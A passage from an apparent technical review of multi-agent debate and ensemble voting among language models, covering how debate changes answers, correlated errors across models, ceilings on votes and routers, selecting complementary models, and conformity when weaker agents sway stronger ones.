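Average accuracy can stay flat while individual answers change in both directions. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents changed their answers in debates between five copies of Qwen3-4B that had been trained on maths. On MATH500, which the model finds fairly easy, 7.5% of answers went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. On AMC23, which contains harder competition problems, 3.5% went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Discussion therefore lowered accuracy on MATH500 and raised it on AMC23, which isn't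 predicted by a model in which discussion has no net effect on accuracy.

Individual accuracy rose by an average of 2.0 points across four maths sets, while the accuracy of the group's vote rose only from 52.8% to 52.9%. The worked example suggests that this happened because the agents' answers also became more alike, so voting could cancel out fewer of their individual mistakes.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. If each right answer in the worked example adds 1.15 to the weights instead of 1, the accuracy of the vote after discussion climbs back to about 74.1%. If right answers count double, it rises to 80.5%. The prediction that discussion won't help therefore holds only if agents can barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

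Discussion can also favor wrong answers. Liu and colleagues describe a problem that asks agents to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which gives 2k + 2. One agent went a step too far and answered 2, the coefficient of k. After discussion, more agents gave the wrong answer, with longer and longer explanations. Before the discussion, wrong answers in this case study averaged 7,121 tokens and right ones 2,227. Liu and colleagues suspect that long, wrong solutions dominate the text the agents read.

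The other doubtful assumption is that agents only count each other's answers. Du and colleagues' debaters did worse on MMLU when they couldn't see each other's reasoning, which should make no difference to an agent that only counts. Counting also can't explain how agents who all start out wrong on a calculation reach the right answer together, since none of them gave that answer at first. It probably better describes how agents handle questions that depend on recall, where the other agents' answers come with little reasoning to check.

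### A theorem in debate's favour

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* presents a theorem with the opposite conclusion, that debate is more accurate than a vote on the initial answers. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) assume that every question has a true "concept", the right way of understanding it, and that an agent that grasps this concept is more likely to answer correctly. Each agent treats the others' responses as evidence about which concept is true. Using Bayes' rule, it multiplies its belief in each concept by the probability of every response if that concept were true.

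They also assume that responses are independent once the concept is fixed, and that at least one initial response is more probable under the true concept than under any other. These assumptions can give a right answer an advantage that it lacks in Choi and colleagues' model, where every answer adds 1 to the weights regardless of its quality.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two theorems are compatible. Discussion is neutral when the agents are alike and read one another equally, and it corrects errors when some responses are more informative, most simply when at least one agent starts out right. But one right agent is not enough, because the others also need to recognise the right answer. In the worked example, at least one of the three agents starts out right in 26 of 27 cases, and the average belief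 still doesn't rise.

The proof itself has gaps. Bad responses can outweigh a good one. If a good response doubles the odds of the true concept relative to a rival, but two other responses each cut those odds by a factor of ten, the odds fall by a factor of 50 overall. Hu and colleagues also compare a group that has a good response with a group that has none, and conclude that accuracy rises in every round. That doesn't follow, because the first group can be more accurate than the second without improving from one round to the next.

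The proof also treats the accuracy of a vote as the average agent's accuracy plus a minor discrepancy, but that discrepancy is the whole benefit of voting. If five independent agents are each right 70% of the time on a two-option question, a majority vote is 13.7 points more accurate than the average agent. Hu and colleagues expect the discrepancy to become negligible in large groups, but in this example it would grow towards 30 points as more agents were added. Even without the other gap, the proof would show only that discussion improves the average agent, which may not be enough to beat a vote.

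Their experiments give debate modest support. Groups of seven agents mostly judged which of two answers was better and debated for up to ten rounds. Debate scored higher than a vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lower in six and the same in one. Most of the differences were smaller than the margins of error, and a debate that ran for all ten rounds would have used 11 times as many model calls as the vote.

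The results also varied by model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with debate on all six tests. On TruthfulQA, where models had to pick the true answer from three, it rose from 72.0% to 74.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 62.4% to 58.5%. The largest change was a drop from 81.8% to 74.0%, when Llama 3.1 8B judged whether statements about sport were plausible. On one test, JudgeBench, Hu and colleagues found that groups tended to become unanimously correct or unanimously wrong within two rounds.

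### Giving right answers an advantage

If neutral discussion doesn't help, one remedy is to make right answers more influential than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues first tried this with an oracle, a program with access to the correct answers. The oracle let agents change wrong answers but stopped them from changing right ones. Average accuracy over the seven benchmarks rose to between 82% and 84%, compared with 76.9% for the plain vote.

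Nobody can use this method in practice, because it needs the answers in advance. The scores also overstate how much better discussion could help, since the oracle also keeps correct answers that were lucky guesses. On HH-RLHF, where ordinary debate scored near chance, the oracle raised accuracy to as much as 66%.

Choi and colleagues then tried two practical rules that use the majority answer as a stand-in for the correct one. Under the "conformist" rule, an agent whose answer matches the previous round's majority keeps it. Under the "follower" rule, an agent adopts the majority answer 30% of the time and otherwise answers again as usual. Both rules improved on ordinary debate, but their best accuracy, about 76%, was still below the vote's 76.9%.

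Nearly all the improvement came from arithmetic and GSM8K, where ordinary debate had done much worse than the vote. On the other five benchmarks, the average after one or two exchanges was about 70% with or without the rules. This is unsurprising, because the rules give agents no information beyond what a vote already uses. They keep discussion from overturning a correct majority but don't help agents recognize a wrong one.

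An agent's confidence could supply some of the missing information. Zhu and colleagues have each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10. They show that weighting answers by confidence raises belief in the right answer on average, if confident answers are more often right. Because language models tend to be overconfident, the researchers train the agents to report confidence that better matches their accuracy. An agent that reports 90% confidence loses about 0.1 points if it is right and 2.3 if it is wrong. With this scoring, an agent that is right 70% of the time loses the fewest points on average by reporting 70%. The training also rewards correct answers during debate, so that agents learn to use each other's confidence.

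Zhu and colleagues also generate a larger pool of initial answers and start the debate with the most varied selection, which makes it more likely that at least one agent begins with the right answer. But this can discard the information about how many answers agree. If seven of ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, choosing four different answers leaves one right answer and three wrong ones. The proof that this selection helps assumes that debates with more distinct answers succeed at least as often, which is doubtful when the most common answer is usually right. Zhu and colleagues report that their methods beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six reasoning benchmarks.

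Yoa and colleagues instead have a leader answer alone, consulting other agents one at a time only when its own token probabilities suggest doubt. The martingale theorem no longer applies to the leader, but that alone doesn't mean its belief in the correct answer will rise. Their proof of an average gain assumes that the consulted agents sometimes give a right answer, that reading a right answer makes the leader more accurate, and that consultation does no harm otherwise. A test of the method has to show that these assumptions hold.

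### Training models to debate

Developers usually train models to solve problems alone, so a model may have had little practice judging another agent's solution. Several research groups have tried training models on debates.

One approach trains models on the results of debates. Results from *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (2025), an early example, suggest that small models have the most to learn this way. On GSM8K, three debating copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 75.1%, compared with 62.8% for one copy, while the 14B version improved only from 92.8% to 94.8%.

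In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a model debate maths problems for one exchange. They then trained the model to prefer solutions that agreed with the final majority over those that didn't, without telling it the correct answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of debates between copies of Llama 8B rose from 32.8% to 59.7%. Training the model only to imitate the majority's solutions reached 34.1%, so the contrast between majority and minority solutions seems to matter.

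Most of that gain also appeared without debate. A single copy of the same model improved from 22.9% to 46.0%, so debate's lead over one agent grew only from 9.9 points to 13.7. On GSM8K the lead shrank from 16.1 points to 4.6. The experiments limited each response to 256 tokens, which probably kept the starting scores low, and part of what the model learned may have been to finish within the limit. Samanta and colleagues report that the improvements persist without it.

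For factual questions, learning from the majority carries an extra risk. When most copies share a misconception, the training rewards it.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by training on maths problems with known answers. They extend the counting model with what they call private critique, in which an agent counts answers and also adds weight according to its own judgement of the reasoning it has read. If this judgement favours the right answer more than the agent's current belief does, belief in that answer rises on average. Suppose each agent in the worked example also has 3 units of weight to distribute by its own judgement. Giving 2 of them to the right answer would leave the agent's expected belief in that answer at 2/3, while giving 2.5 would raise it by 0.5/9, to about 72%. The same half-unit advantage in the next exchange would add only 0.5/15, because the total weight has grown. Later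 rounds therefore help less, while the agents' answers keep becoming more alike.

The training teaches this kind of judgement in two steps:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem and receives a reward for each correct final answer.
2. The software picks two of the solutions, presents one as the model's own and the other as another agent's, and asks the model to find where they conflict, criticise the errors and answer again. A correct final answer earns another reward.

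In the more successful version, the two solutions give the model's most common and second most common answers. Liu and colleagues compared the result with the same model trained only to solve problems alone. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition maths, in percent. The debates had five agents and one exchange, so they used ten calls. The large vote counts 32 answers on three of the sets and four on MATH500:

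| Model and training | Vote on five answers | Debate | Large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, solving alone | 32.8 | 33.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, debate training | 34.1 | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, solving alone | 52.8 | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, debate training | 54.2 | 57.7 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, solving alone | 54.2 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, debate training | 56.7 | 61.6 | 65.0 |

For the largest model, discussion lowered the vote's accuracy by 0.6 points before debate training and raised it by 4.9 points afterwards. This is good evidence that models can learn to benefit from discussion. Among the Qwen3-4B agents, training increased wrong-to-right changes from 5.3% to 9.4% of answers and reduced right-to-wrong changes from 3.3% to 2.2%.

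Liu and colleagues checked two other explanations. Debate training uses more computation, so they stopped it after 125 steps instead of 200. Qwen3-4B still scored 55.8% after debate, compared with 52.9% for the model that trained alone for all 200 steps. They also tried to get the same effect from prompts that told agents to reflect or to verify their reasoning. With these prompts, debates between copies of the ordinary model scored 44.0% and 43.6%, while the debate-trained model scored 51.4% and 49.1%.

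Liu and colleagues did not include a vote on ten answers, which would have used as many calls as the debate. The large vote beat debate for every model, but on most sets it used more than three times as many calls. On MATH500, the large vote used fewer than half as many calls as debate and did about as well. With the debate-trained Qwen3-8B, it scored 88.4%, compared with 88.2% for debate. The large votes were scored with different software, so small differences mean little. Someone who has a debate-trained model may still do better by drawing more separate answers from it.

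The benefit of discussion also mostly disappeared outside maths. Liu and colleagues tested the maths-trained models on common sense, text completion, preferences between replies and professional medicine. The version trained on the two most common answers averaged 73.6% with a vote and 73.8% with debate. Debate helped more on medicine, the most factual of the four, where it raised that version's accuracy from 81.4% to 83.0%. It raised the medical accuracy of the model without debate training from 81.9% to 82.2%.

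## Choosing models that make different mistakes

If every copy of a model makes the same error, a vote among the copies can't correct it. A group of different models may include one that answers correctly, but only if the models tend to fail on different questions. Anyone with a set of graded questions can measure this.

### Measuring shared errors

Suppose two models answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and each model gets 20 wrong. Both get 8 of the same questions wrong, and on 6 of those they choose the same wrong option.

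Both-wrong agreement is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Here it is 6 out of 8, or 75%, compared with about 33% if both models picked at random among the three wrong options.

The error correlation, ρ, measures whether two models tend to fail on the same questions, whichever wrong answers they give. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates, then

ρ = (share of questions both get wrong − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

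If their errors were independent, these two models would both fail on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions, and ρ would be 0. They actually both fail on 8%, so ρ is (0.08 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.25. If they always failed on the same questions, ρ would be 1.

The effective number of voters is how many fully independent voters would correct errors as well as the actual, correlated ones. The usual estimate for n voters with an average correlation of ρ is

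n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five voters with a pairwise error correlation of ρ = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.67, independent voters. Averaging n independent voters divides the variance by n, but averaging n correlated voters divides it only by n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is the effective number of voters. Adding voters can't raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

The all-wrong rate, β, is the share of questions on which every model in the pool is wrong. On those questions, choosing among the models' answers can't produce the right one.

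### How often real models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, with no publicly stated link between them.

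When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company. The difference was 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm, after Kim and colleagues controlled for the other factors they measured. More accurate models also agreed more. In their Helm regression, the predicted agreement on shared errors is 60% for two average models and 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Part of this increase may come from the questions, because the few that accurate models get wrong probably include a larger share with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

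Shared errors also affect cross-model checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models, they overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because the key marked shared errors as correct. The effect was larger for models from the same company as the one that supplied the key.

The leaderboards cover older models, such as Llama 3.1, but newer models share errors too. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (71%). GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of the 15 questions both missed (67%), and the same one as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12 (50%). The rates expected by chance were 38% for Sonnet, 31% for Haiku and 27% for Opus, after accounting for each model's tendency to pick some option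 letters more often than others. The excess was statistically significant for Sonnet and Haiku but not for Opus.

All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. On one of these, all four answered D but the answer key lists B, so the key may be wrong.

Ding's main experiment shows that a model can answer consistently and still often be wrong. Ding used 265,000 answers from three models in the GPT-4.1 family to calculate how well a model's agreement with itself predicted whether its most common answer was right. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of its GPQA tests, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent, but when it reasoned step by step, only 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

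Models also shared errors in a test of specialised knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions written and reviewed by lawyers and law students. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 87% may not be directly comparable with the 60% from Helm, because the share of models that choose one option can differ from the share of pairs that agree. For example, if three of four failing models choose the same option, that is 75% of the models but only three of the six pairs.

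Measured values of ρ imply a small effective number of voters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been independent. Answers were marked against the majority view of 100 people, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

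*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found an average correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. At that level, 30 models would count as only 1.65 independent voters. Repeated answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 of them would count as about 1.1.

A vote can still help when the effective number of voters is small. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt counted as about 2.6 voters, but their combined verdict beat every individual combination. Kohli's panel, by contrast, beat its best member by only 0.2 points on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others.

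### The ceiling on votes and routers

A router is software that reads each question and decides which model should answer it. Like a majority vote, it always returns an answer that one of the models gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that neither method can be right more often than 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Chen tested up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

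The clearest example is a test of 15 models on 200 questions from MMLU-Pro. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an accuracy of 0.850. All 15 models got the same six questions wrong, so β was 0.030 and the ceiling was 0.970. The gap of 0.120 between the best model and the ceiling consists of 24 questions that the best model got wrong and at least one other model got right.

A router can close this gap only if it can predict which model will be right. Chen tried four routers on an easier mix of questions, and none gained much over the best single model. The simplest, trained on the words in each question, scored 0.906 on new questions, compared with 0.901 for the best model. Two more powerful routers did worse than the best model. The fourth, GPT-5 mini, received a description of each model's strengths and sent every question to the best overall model. Chen's results table also lists a router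 gain below zero for MMLU-Pro, although according to the text all four routers ran only on the easier mix. Either way, the paper has no evidence that a router closed the 12-point gap.

Researchers usually report ρ, but Chen proves that ρ can't reveal β in a pool of three or more models. The following invented example shows why. Two pools of three models answer 100 questions with two options each. In both pools, every model gets 20 questions wrong and every pair is wrong together on 8, so ρ is 0.25 throughout and the effective number of voters is 2:

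| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 64 | 56 |
| One wrong | 12 | 36 |
| Two wrong | 24 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 8 |
| Ceiling, 1 − β | 100% | 92% |
| Majority vote | 76% | 92% |

Pool A's vote is less accurate than any of its models despite a perfect ceiling, while Pool B's vote reaches its lower ceiling. The effective number is therefore only a rough guide to how well a vote will do, and β indicates only the ceiling. Finding the vote's actual accuracy requires counting the votes.

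In larger pools, estimates based on ρ tend to understate how often all the models fail together, because some questions are too hard for every model. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%), but a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The prediction was exact for pools of two and became steadily less accurate as Chen added models.

Question format also matters. For each multiple-choice question from GPQA, at least one of 52 models answered correctly. When Chen removed the options and asked 79 of the questions again, all the models failed on the same ten (12.7%). Lucky guesses probably explain part of the difference, since 52 models guessing at random among four options would all miss a question only about three times in ten million. Anyone planning to ask open-ended factual questions should therefore expect a lower ceiling than multiple-choice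 tests suggest.

Chen lists debate among the methods limited by the 1 − β ceiling, but the ceiling applies to debate only if it ends on one of the initial answers. Du and colleagues' agents sometimes reached a correct sum that none of them had given at first, so debate can in principle exceed the ceiling, at least on calculations.

### Trading accuracy for independence

A second model that fails on different questions is useful, but not if it fails on too many. The formula for ρ can be rearranged to show both effects:

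share of questions both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term depends only on the error rates, while the second adds the effect of correlation. In this example, the first model is wrong 20% of the time and the user can choose among four partners:

| Partner | Error rate | ρ | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
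| Different family, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

Replacing a partner model from the same family with an equally accurate one from a different family cuts shared errors by 1.6 percentage points. Most of that benefit disappears if the new partner is wrong five percentage points more often. A more accurate partner from the same family does best.

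The two correlations in the table come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two families had only one model each, and the below-average accuracy of these two models made the mixed pairs look worse. Without them, the share was the same for mixed and same-family pairs under the second classifier.

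The benefit of combining models from different families varies between studies. Chen's models had an average correlation of 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them on MMLU-Pro, while the figures in *SynthAVE* were 0.53 and 0.34. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore only weak evidence that they will fail independently.

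Adding weaker models can make a majority vote less accurate than the best model alone, even when all errors are independent. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time on two-option questions and two others are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right only 86.8% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the best one when it is right. The weaker models must each be right more than 75% of the time for the vote to beat the best model alone, and this threshold is usually higher when errors are correlated.

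Chen tested majority voting in all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models. On MMLU-Pro, the vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the group's best member. On the easier questions, the gap was 2 points.

The Colombian law test shows the same problem. A vote among all 15 models scored 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues blame the loss on correlated errors and conclude that consensus can't improve reliability. But the weakest model scored 0.577, and the average was about 0.75. The vote still beat all but the four strongest models. Without a vote among those four, the test can't show how much of the loss came from shared errors and how much from weaker models.

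Mixing models seems to help when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared three answers from different models with three from the best single model, using six models that scored between 0.74 and 0.865. The correlation was 0.42 between models and 0.80 between repeated answers from one model. The mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average and led in all 60 splits of the samples. On MATH-500, its lead was 2 points and not statistically significant.

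*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses 38 models and ten benchmarks to compare groups of five models that write in different ways with equally accurate groups chosen at random. Under a majority vote, the varied groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right answers per 100 questions, while the random groups gave 12.7 wrong and 71.6 right. Much of the benefit came from questions where the random groups agreed on a wrong answer and the varied groups reached no majority.

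Lower correlation helps when accuracy stays the same, but models that differ more are often less accurate, and the lost accuracy can outweigh the benefit of independence. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove for two-option questions that if errors were fully independent, the best group of a given size would contain the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a slightly weaker model can be a better addition than a stronger one that repeats the group's mistakes.

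### Debates between different models

Zhang and colleagues tested debates that mixed two models, choosing at random between GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B each time an agent had to write an answer. With Du and colleagues' method, the mixed debate averaged 76.7% over nine benchmarks. Debates using only GPT-4o mini averaged 74.3%, and those using only Llama averaged 69.9%. Zhang and colleagues report a 6.4% improvement over the average of those two scores, but the gain over the better model was 2.4 percentage points.

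The results also varied by subject. This table covers the seven benchmarks on which a vote is possible. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and AGIEval draws on entrance and qualification exams:

| Test | Debate, GPT-4o mini | Debate, Llama 3.1 70B | Mixed debate | Self-consistency, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.7 | 84.6 | 83.5 | 82.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.8 | 57.1 | 65.0 | 66.3 |
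| CommonsenseQA | 80.7 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.8 | 92.9 | 92.1 | 93.9 |
| AGIEval | 64.3 | 62.2 | 70.1 | 67.1 |
| GSM8K | 94.9 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 95.7 |
| MATH | 75.4 | 57.3 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| Average | 77.7 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 80.4 |

The mixed debate beat both single-model debates on three of the seven tests. On MATH, where Llama was 18 points weaker, mixing lowered the score by 4 points compared with GPT-4o mini alone. The largest gain was on AGIEval, where the two models were almost equally accurate. This is what we would expect if mixing helps mainly between models of similar strength.

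Mixing models also helped other debate methods less. With AgentVerse, the most elaborate of these, the mixed group averaged 74.0% over the nine benchmarks, below the 75.7% for GPT-4o mini alone.

Most of the gain came from questions that one model's debate solved and the other's did not. A vote between the two models could have solved some of these without discussion, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. In Ferreira and colleagues' larger test of mixed groups, a vote on nine separate answers did slightly better than a debate with the same number of model calls. Self-consistency with GPT-4o mini alone also matched the mixed debate here, although its samples had the advantage of step-by-step prompting. The evidence is therefore stronger for mixing models than for having them debate.

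Discussion makes the agents' later answers depend on one another, and Wynn and colleagues found that a weaker agent can mislead a stronger one. Someone choosing models should therefore measure how often the models make the same errors in their initial answers.

### Selecting a group with graded questions

A user can choose a group by having every candidate model answer the same graded questions:

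1. Collect questions that resemble the intended use in subject and format. Set half of them aside.
2. Ask each model every question separately, and record the actual answer, not only whether it was right. Record refusals as well.
3. Read the questions that every model got wrong, and remove any that are faulty. Then calculate β and the accuracy of the best model. If 1 − β is barely higher than that accuracy, a vote or router isn't worth trying.
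4. Start with the most accurate model. Among the others with similar accuracy, find those that are most often right where it is wrong.
5. Add the model or pair that raises the accuracy of the actual vote the most, and stop when no addition helps. Let the best model break ties.
6. Test the chosen group on the questions set aside, against the best model alone and against self-consistency with the same number of calls.

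Step 3 matters because shared failures may come more from the questions than from the models. All 15 models failed on five of the Colombian law questions. One of these questions depended on a government resolution that the models had not received, and another on a disputed point of legal doctrine.

*The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (Kotte, 2026) tested the rule in step 4 on models that mark names and other items in a text. A second model helped rank the first model's outputs by how likely they were to be wrong. Choosing the second model that was most often right on the first model's errors achieved 82% of the gain from the best possible choice. Choosing the most accurate second model achieved about 70%, no better than choosing at random. The gain also depended on which model came first. On one dataset, Gemma helped XLM-R four times as much as XLM-R helped Gemma.

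According to Kotte, the rule needs about 100 errors by the first model. A model that is wrong 15% of the time makes that many on about 670 questions. Kotte did not test question answering. The rule does not count questions that only the partner gets wrong, so step 4 also requires similar accuracy.

This invented example uses 400 questions, on which the best model is right 340 times and wrong 60 times:

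| Partner | Accuracy | Right where the best model is wrong | Wrong where the best model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 82% | 15 | 27 |
| C | 80% | 27 | 47 |
| D | 65% | 30 | 110 |

D corrects the most errors but contradicts the best model's right answers far too often. As a verifier, C exposes at least 12 more errors than B would by answering correctly, but it also raises 20 more false alarms. Which of the two is better depends on how harmful an undetected error is compared with an unnecessary check.

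For a three-way vote, the user also has to know how often B and C agree on an answer that differs from the best model's. Suppose they are both right on 10 of the best model's errors and agree on the same wrong answer on 6 of the questions the best model gets right. The vote then corrects 10 answers and makes 6 wrong, for an accuracy of 344 out of 400, or 86%, compared with 85% for the best model. At least one of the three is right on 372 questions, or 93%, so the vote closes only an eighth of the gap between 85% and 93%. The net gain of 4 from 16 changed answers could also easily be due to chance.

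Testing on fresh questions is essential because fifteen models allow 455 groups of three, and a search over that many groups will find some that did well by luck. Weighting votes by accuracy reduces the harm from weak members, but it can't remove errors that the members share. Kohli tried weighted votes and a more complex statistical method on four datasets, and neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent voters would have achieved.

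### Choosing without an answer key

Users without graded questions can compare models with Tieman and Markou's method, which needs only ordinary replies to the same prompts. It compresses two models' replies together, as a computer shrinks a file, and measures how much space this saves compared with compressing them separately. A larger saving means that the replies share more patterns. Adjusted for reply length and character frequency, this measure predicted which pairs of models would choose the same wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The relationship was modest, so the method is better suited to choosing between models of similar known accuracy than to replacing a test.

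Gorbett and colleagues instead look for contradictions. They ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. If both models accept both claims in 6 of 100 pairs, they share errors on at least 6% of the pairs.

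Counting contradictions gives only a minimum for the number of errors, because two models that both reject the true claim and accept the false one contradict neither themselves nor each other. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false on three of the datasets, while the contradictions revealed between 2% and 11%.

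## Stopping a wrong agent from swaying the group

When models make different mistakes, often at least one starts out right. That helps little if that model drops its answer as soon as it reads the others. It may do so because most others disagree, because one of them argues well, or because a message seems to come from a reliable source. Researchers call yielding to a majority "conformity" and often compare it to Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which actors unanimously gave an obviously wrong answer to see whether a real participant would go along.

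These causes are hard to tell apart in an ordinary debate, because the agent reads the others' answers and arguments together. A tester can separate them by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What the tester changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure of numbers | How many other agents give the wrong answer | Messages contain an answer and no reasoning |
| A persuasive argument | The reasoning given for the wrong answer | How many agents give that answer |
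| Deference to a source | The description of the agent that wrote a message | The message itself, word for word |

### Groups with weaker members

Wynn and colleagues formed every possible group of three agents from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared a vote on the initial answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Alone, the three models scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU. The table shows the seven mixed groups, in percent, averaged over five runs of 100 questions:

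| Group | CommonsenseQA vote | Debate | MMLU vote | Debate | GSM8K vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPT-4o mini, 1 Llama | 74.8 | 74.0 | 82.6 | 81.0 | 93.6 | 94.6 |
| 1 GPT-4o mini, 2 Llama | 66.2 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 88.4 | 92.8 |
| 2 GPT-4o mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 | 72.4 | 82.8 | 80.8 | 93.4 | 93.0 |
| 1 GPT-4o mini, 2 Mistral | 62.4 | 59.4 | 65.8 | 58.8 | 90.2 | 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 | 50.2 | 51.8 | 43.6 | 82.6 | 75.8 |
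| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 | 46.8 | 40.0 | 28.0 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 | 65.4 | 57.8 | 63.4 | 86.8 | 90.2 |

The largest drop was on MMLU, where the accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Llama alone scored about twice that, and random guessing among the four options would score 25%. Debate also lowered accuracy by 6.8 to 8.2 points on every test when two Llama agents outnumbered the weak model, Mistral. With two GPT-4o mini agents and one Mistral, the losses were no larger than the margins of error.

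A weaker partner can't fully explain the drops in accuracy, because three copies of Mistral debating only each other fell from 33.6% to 24.4% on MMLU. On CommonsenseQA, debate lowered the score of every group, though the drop for three copies of GPT-4o mini was very slight.

Debate helped the mixed groups in six of the 21 comparisons. The biggest gain was 5.6 points on MMLU, for the group with one agent of each model, but that group still scored 19 points below GPT-4o mini alone. Only one of the six gains raised a group's score above its best member's, by 1.4 points.

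Wynn and colleagues also tracked how individual agents changed their answers. Most agents that started out wrong stayed wrong, and more agents went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Some agents that kept a right answer in the first round gave it up in the second. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. The cause could be conformity or the arguments themselves, because an agent with no allies reads two arguments against its answer and none in favour.

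Wynn and colleagues tried to make agents care only about being right by promising each one a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and telling it to maximise the total. Right-to-wrong changes did not fall significantly, and in many cases they became more common. The instruction might help if agents give way in order to be agreeable, but it may fail because it gives them no new information. An agent that can't judge the arguments may reasonably decide that the majority's answer is its best chance of the payoff.

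### Majorities that start out right or wrong

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave agents logic puzzles in which each character is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). The agents had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. They discussed one character at a time and could then revise their answer for that character, so Wu and colleagues could compare each agent's position before and after every exchange.

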